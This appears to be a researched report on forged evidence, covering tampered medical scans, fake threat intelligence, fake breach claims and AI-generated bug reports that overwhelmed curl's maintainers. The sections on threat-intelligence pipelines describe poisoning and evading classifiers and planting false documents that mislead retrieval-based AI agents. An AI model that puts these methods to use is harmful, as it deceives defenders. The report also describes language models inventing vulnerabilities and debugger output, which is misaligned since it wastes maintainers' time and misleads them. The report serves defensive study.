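CT-GAN alters the scan itself, so everyone who reads it gets the same false evidence. The forgeries deceived both the radiologists and the AI tool, although the researchers had not tailored them to that tool. A second opinion on the same file is therefore a weak check. The hospital needs separate evidence, such as a new scan, an earlier one or a biopsy.

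Software can also miss a change that people see. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) found that AI models kept giving the same answers about lesions after researchers had erased them from the images. Two trainee physicians examined 128 of the images, and the researchers scored the models again on the erased images in which neither trainee saw a lesion.

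### Can people recognise newer forgeries?

The forger of 2019 had to train a specialised model. Today a general-purpose image generator can produce a plausible X-ray from a written description.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays. Half were genuine, and the rest came from ChatGPT or RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays. According to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026), only 7 of the 17 noticed the ChatGPT images before learning the study's purpose. Afterwards, the radiologists correctly classified 75 per cent of the images in the ChatGPT set and 70 per cent of those in the RoentGen set, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

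The radiologists' individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58 to 92 per cent and did not depend on years of experience. The forgeries often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. Even so, JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate for both real and fake images.

Forgeries based on a real scan are harder to recognise. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists 320 real and 1,280 synthetic X-rays from two newer models. The radiologists recognised 56.1 per cent of the forgeries made from text alone, but only 34.0 per cent of those made from text and a healthy person's X-ray.

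The radiologists also mistook 7.6 per cent of the real X-rays for forgeries, which would matter more in a hospital than in the experiment, where four out of five images were fake. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays are forgeries based on real scans. At these rates, radiologists would flag 34 of the forgeries and about 7,600 genuine images, so fewer than 1 in 200 flagged images would be forgeries.

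Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the forgeries they had missed, next to real X-rays of the same disease. They picked out the forgery 79 per cent of the time for one model and 84 per cent for the other. Training with such pairs might help, but the study did not test this. Radiologists at work also rarely have a genuine image for comparison.

How easily doctors can spot fake images depends heavily on the type of generator. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists always recognised images from CycleGAN, an older design, as fake, but recognised diffusion images only 22.7 per cent of the time. The test used just four images of each type.

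Some studies give more encouraging results. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that 182 radiologists, tested with 20 synthetic and 10 real images, recognised 75.0 per cent of the synthetic images and 83.4 per cent of the real ones. They did better with X-rays (91 per cent) than with CT scans (70 per cent). In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 74 per cent of synthetic X-rays, and when they voted, they classified 96.7 per cent of all the X-rays correctly. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, however, four readers did no better than chance on bone scans.

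These studies mostly used wholly generated images, and participants judged whether each was real. The results do not show how radiologists today would respond to a tumour added to an otherwise genuine CT scan, especially if nobody had warned them.

### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector looks for traces that a generator leaves in an image, such as unusual noise. Detectors designed for photographs may not work on scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for a camera's characteristic noise, but it failed without modification because the calculations that produce a CT image alter the noise.

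Newer detectors learn from altered scans, but they may not recognise alterations made by a generator that was not used in their training. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, trained a detector on CT scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others, including CT-GAN. Because a forgery occupies little of a scan, the detector examines small patches separately and gives the most revealing ones more weight. Its average AUC was 92.0 per cent, compared with 62.1 to 82.9 per cent for 14 other detectors. All the scans came from one collection of chest images, so the detector's performance on other parts of the body and other hospitals' scanners is unknown.

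In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten image-editing models to add lesions to 30,000 X-rays, brain scans and eye photographs and to remove lesions from 30,000 others. Their detector classified 99.2 per cent of test images correctly after training on images from all ten models. When they left images from four models out of the training data, accuracy fell to 93.9 per cent. The test set still included images from the other six, so accuracy on the four unfamiliar models alone may have been lower.

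In that test, the share of genuine images that the detector wrongly flagged also rose, from 0.8 to 7.1 per cent. General-purpose AI models did much worse than the specialised detector, with accuracies between 53 and 69 per cent.

Neither test included an adaptive attacker, who could train a generator to evade the detector.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature doesn't depend on how realistic a forgery looks. The scanner first computes a hash, a short number that depends on every part of the file. It then uses a secret key to produce a signature for that hash:

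h = Hash(scan)

s = Sign(secret key, h)

The radiologist's software recomputes the hash from the file it receives and uses the matching public key to check that hash against s. If anyone has changed even one voxel, the hash will be different and the check will fail. An attacker who doesn't have the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered scan.

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the image was genuine at that point. Malware on the scanner's computer could add a tumour before the file is signed, or a patient could send someone else to be scanned under the patient's name. Authenticated meters have the same limitation.

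Where a scan is signed therefore matters. The device in the hospital test sat between the scanner and the PACS server, so signing at the server would have certified a scan that had already been altered. A signature added at the scanner would have exposed any later change.

The radiologist's software must also check for missing signatures, because an attacker could delete one. This is difficult if older scanners cannot sign scans, since the hospital must then accept some unsigned ones. Legitimate changes such as cropping also invalidate a signature, so the hospital would need to keep the signed original.

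### Encryption and watermarks

Encryption protects a scan as it travels between two machines. If it had worked properly, it would have stopped the hidden device from reading or altering the dummy's images. It does not protect against malware on either machine, where the scan is unencrypted.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the image. In a simple version, the scanner sets the last binary digit of every voxel's value according to a secret pattern. If an attacker replaces 4,096 voxels, about half of the new digits will match the pattern by chance, and the other 2,048 or so will reveal the tampering and its location. An attacker who knows the pattern can restore it. The watermark also adds a little noise, and Mirsky and colleagues mention a concern that this could interfere with diagnosis.

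None of these measures helps much with an image from outside the hospital. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could alter their own normal X-ray to show disease and use it in an insurance claim. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises clinicians to verify the source of such images and compare them with the patient's history before making decisions. An insurer could likewise request the original scan directly from the hospital that made it.

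### Adoption and known cases

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supported signatures by 2019, and some PACS suppliers offered them. But Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a PACS that used them, and they found no medical product that used watermarks to detect tampering. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt PACS traffic because "it is not common practice".

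Adoption may have improved since then, but in March 2026 RSNA was still recommending invisible watermarks and signatures at the moment of capture, which suggests they were not yet routine.

The evidence of malicious use is also limited. The hospital test involved a dummy, and the reader study used scans from a research collection. *MedForge* calls such tampering "not merely hypothetical", but supports this by listing what forgers could do, such as commit insurance fraud, rather than by describing an incident. Wang and colleagues also name fraud as a risk but did not look for cases. These studies show that the attack is feasible, but they do not confirm that a criminal has used it on a patient's scan.

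## Forged reports about cyber threats

Security teams can rarely check a report of an attack on another company as directly as a hospital can check a doubtful scan by repeating it, because the evidence is on someone else's computers. They rely on threat intelligence, the reports and data feeds that defenders share about attackers, their tools and their methods. Much of this material comes from social media, blogs and forums, where attackers can also publish.

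### From a post to a blocking rule

Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, combined the designs of earlier systems into a pipeline with five stages:

1. Programs collect text from social media, blogs, companies' reports and databases of vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit).
2. A classifier discards text that has nothing to do with security, and other models extract details such as internet addresses, product names and methods of attack.
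3. Analysts see the results on a dashboard and confirm or reject them. The system puts confirmed alerts into a standard format for sharing.
4. The system ranks the threats by severity and urgency.
5. The organisation acts on them, for example by blocking an address, and analysts can search the stored reports. Confirmed reports may also become training data for the classifier.

A false report normally enters at the first stage, where an attacker only has to publish it. If analysts confirm and share it, it can enter other organisations' pipelines through a partner they trust. If it becomes training data, it can distort later decisions about unrelated reports. AI assistants that search documents to answer analysts' questions are another entry point, because they may find a false report that no analyst has checked.

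Collecting only from trusted sources would keep out many forgeries, but also some early warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite a study that found tweets about flaws up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database listed them.

### Fake reports from a small language model

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write false reports. They trained it further for 23 hours on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and let it write the rest. When the sentence described APT41, a Chinese group, as a state-sponsored espionage group, the model added that the group was Russian and based in Moscow.

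Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 generated ones.

| Text | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 206 (73.6%) | 74 (26.4%) |
| Generated | 220 (78.6%) | 60 (21.4%) |

The professionals were right 47.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper's figure of 36.8 per cent does not match its own counts.) But they could not use a search engine, and looking up APT41 would have exposed the false claim at once. The study shows that experts could not recognise the forgeries from the writing alone.

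The researchers also fed a fake text about the SolarWinds hack to a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The hack, discovered in 2020, began with a supplier of network software. The program added two invented attack methods, "clicks an icon" and "connect the service", to its entry on the hack. A search for attacks that used "clicks an icon" then returned SolarWinds, and a search for the methods used in the hack returned both true and false answers.

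These inventions were too vague to do much harm. Ranade and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead insert chosen addresses or program names so that the system would treat them as harmless, but they did not test this.

### Three attacks on one pipeline

Shafee and colleagues tested evasion, flooding and poisoning. Their main target was a neural network that classifies tweets as security-related or not. The data contained 11,074 security tweets and 20,207 others, all from 2016 to 2018. They also used two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, as classifiers.

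For the evasion attack, the researchers created texts that resembled threat reports but had nothing to do with security. A program picked out the three most important words or word fragments in each genuine security tweet, and ChatGPT kept these while rewriting the text around them. For example, a warning about "Remote Code Execution (RCE)" might become an announcement of a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module". The researchers revised their prompt until the specialised network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the results. Three analysts then rejected 1,340 of the 11,074 texts for not looking enough like security writing.

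A false positive in this experiment is an irrelevant text that the classifier accepts as a threat report. The table gives the false positive rates for the experiment and for a repeat with 2,000 excerpts from longer reports.

| Classifier | Tweets, first prompt | Tweets, final prompt | Report excerpts, final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% |
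| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% |

The specialised network may have done worst partly because the researchers had tuned the prompt against it. Its 97 per cent figure excludes the texts the analysts had rejected. The paper also gives 85 per cent, which apparently includes them.

The classifiers judged a text's subject, not its accuracy, so these rates do not show how often they mistook false claims for true ones. An invented report of a cyber attack is still about security, so a classifier that accepted it would be correct. An attacker spreading a false warning therefore doesn't need evasion to pass this stage.

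For the flooding attack, GPT-3.5 wrote ten paraphrases of each genuine security tweet, and 88 per cent of the 110,740 results passed the classifier. A simpler program replaced names with others of the same type, so a report might link a flaw to the wrong product, and 82 per cent of its 23,547 texts passed. The researchers did not ask analysts to work through the fake texts, so the experiment does not measure how much time they would waste or how many real threats they would hide.

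For the poisoning attack, they took the 9,402 irrelevant texts that the network had misclassified, labelled them as security-related, and added them to its training data over seven rounds. The table shows three of the rounds.

| Fake texts added so far | Security texts missed (false negatives) | False positives | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 734 | 638 | 0.93 |
| 4,500 | 1,000 | 890 | 0.90 |
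| 9,402 | 5,537 | 2,373 | 0.57 |

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of accepted texts that really are about security, with recall R, the share of security texts that the classifier accepts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the last round, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.49, so the network missed about half of the genuine security texts. By then, almost half of the training texts labelled as security-related were fake. A real attacker would need analysts to confirm thousands of irrelevant texts as threats, which the experiment assumed would happen. The three analysts who reviewed the texts knew the texts were fake and judged only whether they resembled security writing.

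### One false document in an AI assistant's library

Many AI analysts use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the results. To exploit this, an attacker needs a document that the search will return and that will steer the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that optimises for both. Unlike prompt injection, it can work without any instruction to the model, since a false statement of fact may be enough.

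*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested false documents on AI agents that work out how to exploit vulnerabilities. Companies can use such agents to learn whether an attack would work on their systems. Each document looked like a researcher's write-up and contained an invented technical claim, such as that a built-in protection blocks the attack. An agent that relied on this claim might dismiss a real vulnerability. Each document took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

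The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities. It rejected the false claims about three well-documented ones, including Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. The other eight had become public after the model's training data ended, and it accepted the false claims about seven of them. It rejected the false claim about the eighth, a flaw in the database program Redis, because it had learned enough about how Redis works. An earlier model had accepted the same claim.

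Park and colleagues attribute this pattern to the evidence available to the model. The model can reject a claim that contradicts the code in front of it or something it learned in training. It has no such basis for rejecting a claim about how unfamiliar software behaves when it runs, and none of the agents tried to check the exact version or run a test. Newer models will know more about these eight vulnerabilities, but the same problem will arise with flaws disclosed later.

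In some tests, the researchers removed correct documents so the false one had no competition. These tests resemble the first hours or days after a disclosure, but they overstate the danger once reliable accounts exist.

They also tested two defences. The first, a prompt telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not, cut acceptance of the false claims from 100 per cent to about zero in five training exercises. The agent could consult source code in these exercises. Without such evidence, the prompt could make the agent more cautious but could not supply the right answer. The second defence, retrieving several documents, helped only when at least one was correct. An attacker could respond by publishing several false documents that agree with each other, though the study did not test this.

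### Invented breaches

The clearest forgeries outside the laboratory are false claims to have stolen a company's data. In January 2024, someone on a hacking forum offered what they said were the records of 48,606,700 customers of the car rental company Europcar, with a sample of 31, according to Cyber Daily. The Siasat Daily's *Hackers likely used ChatGPT to create fake data breach* reports that a threat intelligence service alerted the company.

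Europcar found that the addresses in the sample did not exist, the postcodes did not match the states, and none of the email addresses were in its database. PC Gamer's *No honour among thieves as ChatGPT used to create fake leak* reports that HackManac, which tracks breaches, then marked the claim as false. Europcar blamed ChatGPT, but AI use is only suspected. Cyware's *Europcar Denies Data Breach of 50 Million Users, Says Data is Fake* (2024) reports that security researchers suggested the records could have come from ordinary software that generates realistic test data.

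A larger case began in January 2026, when a new group called 0APT listed more than 190 supposed victims within a week. It claimed to run ransomware and to have stolen their files. Computer Weekly reports that the list mixed invented companies with real ones such as BASF, Foxconn and Hitachi. Some companies reportedly began responding as if they had been attacked, according to Intel 471's *Likely fake ransomware operator 0APT causes panic* (2026). The "stolen" files were several terabytes each, and the parts Intel 471 downloaded contained nothing useful.

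In April, a rival gang broke into 0APT's servers and published the logs. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) concludes from them that 0APT made up all of its original victims, probably to attract criminal partners. None of these accounts shows that 0APT used AI, and a list of company names and files full of meaningless data could be made without it.

In a case from December 2026, AI was used to create fake data, but the intended victims were criminals. *Japanese artist creates 600 million fake records with AI* (Morales, 2026) reports that Sogen Handa put the records on a deliberately insecure website so that buyers of stolen data would have to check what they were paying for. The records could also mislead defenders if someone sold them as a genuine leak.

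### Clues that blame someone else

A forger can also use a real attack to mislead investigators about who was responsible. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malware contained a record of the tools used to build it, which exactly matched the record in older malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the record did not fit the program's code, because someone had copied it from the Lazarus malware.

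In 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. There is no sign that the forgers used AI, and they would not have needed it to copy the record. Researchers exposed the forgery by checking an easily copied clue against something harder to fake.

A false report can also lead readers to blame the wrong attacker, without any tampering with malware. For instance, the text GPT-2 generated about APT41 would have led a reader to blame Russia for a Chinese group's activities.

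### When ten reports count as one

An analyst who cannot check a claim directly may look for other reports that agree with it. How strongly those reports support the claim depends on whether their authors found the evidence independently.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspicious server belongs to attackers, which is odds of 1 to 9. A certain type of threat feed lists 40 per cent of such servers when they are hostile and 10 per cent when they are harmless. A listing is therefore four times as likely if the server is hostile, and k independent listings change the odds to

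odds = (1/9) × 4ᵏ

One listing raises the probability that the server is hostile from 10 to 31 per cent, two raise it to 64 per cent, and ten raise it above 99.99 per cent. But if nine of the ten feeds automatically copy the first, they will list any server it lists, hostile or not, so their listings add no information and the probability stays at 31 per cent.

The 0APT case contains a harmless example of two reports that count as one source. ThaiCERT's *Infighting in the Ransomware Scene* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, relies on Halcyon for its statement that the gang invented its victims. Intel 471's examination of the files in February is separate evidence.

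Copies of a report are harder to recognise when the wording changes. Shafee and colleagues used only a language model to turn each tweet into ten that looked different. An analyst can look for mistakes or unusual details that the copies share, and trace the claim back to whoever first saw the evidence.

Claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. Ranade and colleagues wrote that the VirusTotal attack "compromised several intrusion detection systems" and cited MITRE, whose current entry does not support this.

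### Scoring sources by reputation

Some systems try to measure a source's reliability automatically. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, adapted PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A language model compares pairs of documents, and if a later one seems to continue the discussion in an earlier one, the system treats this as a citation. The basic score of document d, in a collection of n documents, is

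score(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ share(c, d) × score(c)

The sum covers every document c that cites d, and share(c, d) is the fraction of c's citations, weighted by strength, that go to d. A document therefore scores well if other high-scoring documents support it. The system then lowers the scores of old documents and gives credit for an author's earlier work.

In one test, an attacker described a web domain as harmless in a blog before using it in an attack. The language model's answer to the analyst listed the domain as benign without the scores and as unknown with them. In another test, the researchers planted ten false excerpts about each of several hacking groups. The model answered four of five questions correctly and gave no answer to the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false excerpts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that five questions and about 300 excerpts are too few for reliable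 success rates.

The method also penalises an unknown researcher who is first to report a real threat. The study did not measure how often this would happen or test an adaptive attacker. By the formula, ten new, uncited posts that each cite only the attacker's blog would raise the blog's basic score from 0.15/n to 1.425/n, a factor of 9.5. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small set of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree.

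### Checking, signing and waiting

A company can often check a claim about its systems against its own records. Europcar could tell that the supposed customer data was fake without knowing who had made it, because the email addresses were not in its database. For ransomware, GuidePoint Security's *0APT and the Victims Who Weren't* (2026) advises looking for a ransom note, encrypted files or a message from the gang. If a company finds none of these, the report considers 0APT's listing of it as a victim almost certainly false.

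This check is less decisive when the forger has some genuine data. Shafee and colleagues mention criminals who repackage old leaks as new ones, and those records could match a company's database even if no new breach had occurred. A company's records also cannot settle a claim about a domain that attackers have not yet used, because they would show no suspicious traffic to it whether the claim in the attacker's blog was true or false.

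Digital signatures can protect a threat feed from tampering, such as an outsider inserting a false address, just as they can protect a medical scan. But if the publisher believed a forged blog post and based a report on it, the report's signature would still be valid.

A defender can also delay automatic action until a second, independent source confirms a claim. Park and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agents pass a plan to a person if it depends mainly on one claim the agents cannot verify. Waiting for an official database to confirm a threat could take months, so a company might block a suspicious address for a few hours while someone investigates. It should require stronger evidence before acting on a report that something is safe. The attacker's blog in the *AuthRank* test advised readers to suppress alerts about the domain, and a company that automatically followed this advice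 would have switched off its own warning before the attack began.

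## False vulnerability reports and alarms that use up defenders' time

Checking a threat report takes a company time, even if the report turns out to be false. Someone who sends enough false reports could keep a security team busy without deceiving anyone for long.

The best-documented case of this overload is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. In 2019, the project began a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that hosts such programmes. From the start, the money attracted people who searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in the results unchecked, but the team could dismiss those reports quickly. When people began using language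 models, the reports took longer to reject.

### Why the reports looked credible

Stenberg described two early examples in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post from January 2024. In the first, a user claimed that details of a serious, still secret vulnerability had leaked online. The user mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg soon saw that the report mixed up details of older vulnerabilities.

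The second example was more convincing. A user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The report was neat, detailed and in good English, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and could not find the error. He then questioned the user, whose answers contained more made-up claims, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the answers but could not be sure.

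Signs of AI writing are a poor reason to reject a report, because honest reporters may use AI to translate their findings into English. Technical detail is not reliable evidence that a report is genuine either. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzed a report that described a faulty function, a crash and debugger output, none of which was real. A debugger is a tool for examining a program as it runs, so its output used to suggest that someone had at least run the program, but a language model can write such output without running anything.

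### What the reports cost

By July 2025, about 20 per cent of that year's submissions to curl were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), three or four of the security team's seven members each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

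Sending a report costs far less than checking one. Stenberg's slides cite an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The company calculated that reviewing them all, at 30 minutes each, would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast Security sells security software, so it has an interest in the comparison.

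The table shows how the share of genuine vulnerabilities fell and then recovered.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the bounty to the end of 2023 | 415 in total | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| Sixteen hours in January 2026 | 7 | none |
| March and April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One batch from an AI scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% |
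| One week in November 2026 | 8 | none |

### Ending the rewards

In a May 2025 statement, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Stenberg announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the team would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. He compared the flood of slop to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so much traffic that it stops working. He added that the team had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help.

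Bans did little because a banned user could open a new account. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project ended the bounty on 31 January, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg said he wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". He also felt that some reporters acted in bad faith, exaggerating their findings and arguing about them instead of helping to fix them. Six months earlier, he had written that many reporters seemed to sincerely believe they were helping. His posts contain no evidence that anyone set out to exhaust the team. The case is not a known attack campaign, but it shows what a deliberate attacker could exploit.

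Money is probably only part of the explanation. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards, yet the number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year.

It is also hard to tell whether ending the rewards worked. Reports fell sharply in February, but the project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub at the same time. Stenberg acknowledged in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move might partly explain the drop. On 1 March, the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. It was soon getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, and most were now of high quality.

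Asked what he had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he describes a poll in which developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. The poll supports his explanation, although he calls it unscientific.

### From false reports to too many accurate ones

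People were using AI to find real flaws in curl while the fabricated reports were still arriving. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent the first accurate report that seemed to have relied on AI. A few weeks later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The list led to about 50 fixes, according to *A new breed of analyzers*, another of Stenberg's posts. A ban on AI at that point would have blocked these findings as well as the fabricated reports.

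By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. That is almost as many as it confirmed in the nearly seven years when it paid rewards. Nearly all were minor. The most serious could, in rare circumstances, have let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix two weeks earlier than planned, according to *A UAF turned RCE* (2026). The team noticed this report despite the overload, perhaps because it included a complete demonstration that they could run.

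Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop had been "practically gone" since the spring, but the workload kept growing. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so its members could rest. According to his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days in October.

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner delivered 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Another 25 findings, all rated low severity, arrived in the first week of December, and Stenberg said the team would leave them until after its next release.

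An accurate report of a trivial fault can take longer to deal with than a crudely faked one, because someone has to work out whether the fault matters. An attacker could therefore flood a team with real but minor faults by running a good analyser and reporting everything it finds as a vulnerability.

### Alarm flooding and the base rate

Programs that appeared around 2001 created a similar overload on purpose. They targeted intrusion detectors, which raise an alarm when network traffic matches a known attack pattern. The programs sent harmless traffic that matched these patterns so that an attacker could hide a real intrusion among the false alarms.

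Even without a flood, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, applied this argument to intrusion detection. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless events. A million events include 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 events, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

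99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. In general, if p is the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching every attack would hardly change the result, because the defender would get 100 real alarms instead of 99, along with the same 9,999 false ones. To make half of the alarms real, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. An attacker who sends bait traffic raises that rate.

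### What a flood does to a team

Suppose a company gets 100 alarms a day, one of which is real, and its analysts can check 120, so they normally check them all. One day an attacker adds 500 false alarms. If the analysts choose 120 of the 600 at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of checking the real one.

They could instead work through the alarms in order of arrival. 480 would be left at the end of the day, so an alarm that came in the next morning would wait four days. An intruder who needed a few hours to copy the company's files would finish long before then. The analysts can check only 20 more alarms a day than normally arrive, so they would need 24 days to clear the backlog from one day's flood. A team able to check 200 a day would start with a backlog of 400 and clear it in four days.

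The analysts could also check all 600 alarms by spending a fifth of the usual time on each, but they would probably make more mistakes.

### Asking for proof

Stenberg advises reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that the team can run to see the fault occur. Nobody can write a working reproducer for an invented function or crash. Similarly, an intrusion detector can ignore messages that do not belong to an established connection, since a sender using a false address usually cannot establish one.

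A reproducer proves that a program behaves as described, but not that the behaviour is dangerous. The 45 scanner findings came with reproducers, and the team still concluded that 40 of them were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that making a reproducer, which used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, now takes "just a prompt or two".

A strict rule could also exclude people who find a real error but cannot trigger it. In September 2025, Rogers reported a mistake in an old curl feature. Another fault prevented anyone from reaching it, so no reproducer could have worked, but the report led the project to remove the feature.

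curl's disclosure policy also asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words. People who understand what they have found should manage this easily, though it may be harder for those who write little English. Stenberg has not measured the effect of either request. Slop disappeared at about the time the tools improved, so its disappearance is weak evidence for both.

### Reputation, deposits and limits

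HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report. This is a mild penalty for experienced users and has almost no effect on someone who can open a new account. Most people who report a problem in curl have never sent the project anything before, and Rogers was one of them. If the team gave priority to reporters it knew, it would delay many useful reports. It could still be fooled, because the false buffer overflow came from an account in good standing.

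Some readers of Stenberg's blog proposed a deposit, which the project would refund if the report was valid. The bounty paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability. Someone who gave their report a 5 per cent chance of success could expect to gain about $57, and a deposit would have to be around $60 to offset that. The $1 payment that some readers suggested would have deterred few people who believed in their chances. Now that the project pays no reward, even a small deposit might deter them. A deposit would not stop a well-funded attacker, who could send 500 reports with $60 deposits for $30,000.

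The project has never tried deposits. Stenberg objects that international payments and refunds would create more work, and that some people with genuine findings would not pay. One reader who worked with curl at a company said neither he nor his employer could pay a deposit.

Rate limits restrict how much each person can send. In October 2026, the project lowered its limit on open proposed code changes to two per contributor, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg has not said how well this works. A similar limit on vulnerability reports would have delayed most of Rogers's list, while an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

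The pause in July was the most drastic limit. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while and said he knew of only one person who had sent a report anyway. But anyone who found a serious flaw that month had no normal way to report it, and he admitted that he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

### Sharing and sorting the work

Since 26 October 2026, the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this does not reduce the work per report, but he hoped it would spread the work among more people. By 14 November, he had counted more than 50 reports under the new policy. A week later, he wrote that it was attracting new contributors, although he spent more time reviewing what they sent. The policy excludes nobody, but it gives attackers slightly longer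 to exploit minor flaws before users receive a fix.

Sorting by severity lets the team deal with the most dangerous problems first. Over the last few years, it could quickly judge more than 90 per cent of submissions to be below high severity. It can usually trust a reporter who rates a problem as minor, because reporters almost never understate their findings. A deliberate attacker would call everything critical, so the team would have to check each rating itself.

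Grouping similar alarms works well when the false ones are repetitive. If all 500 false alarms in the earlier example came from one address and matched one pattern, the analysts could treat them as a single item. They would then have 101 items to check, within their limit of 120. An attacker can prevent this by varying the patterns and addresses. Grouping can also hide a real attack that resembles the false alarms. If the real alarm were grouped with the 500 false ones and an analyst opened one at random, the chance of picking it would be 1 in 501. For vulnerability reports, grouping would help with duplicates, which Stenberg says have become common because several people run the same tools.

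With automated triage, software would sort the reports first. Suppose 10 of 200 reports are genuine, and a program rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and 20 per cent of the genuine ones. The team would then have 27 reports to read, 8 of them genuine, and would miss the 2 genuine reports that the program rejected.

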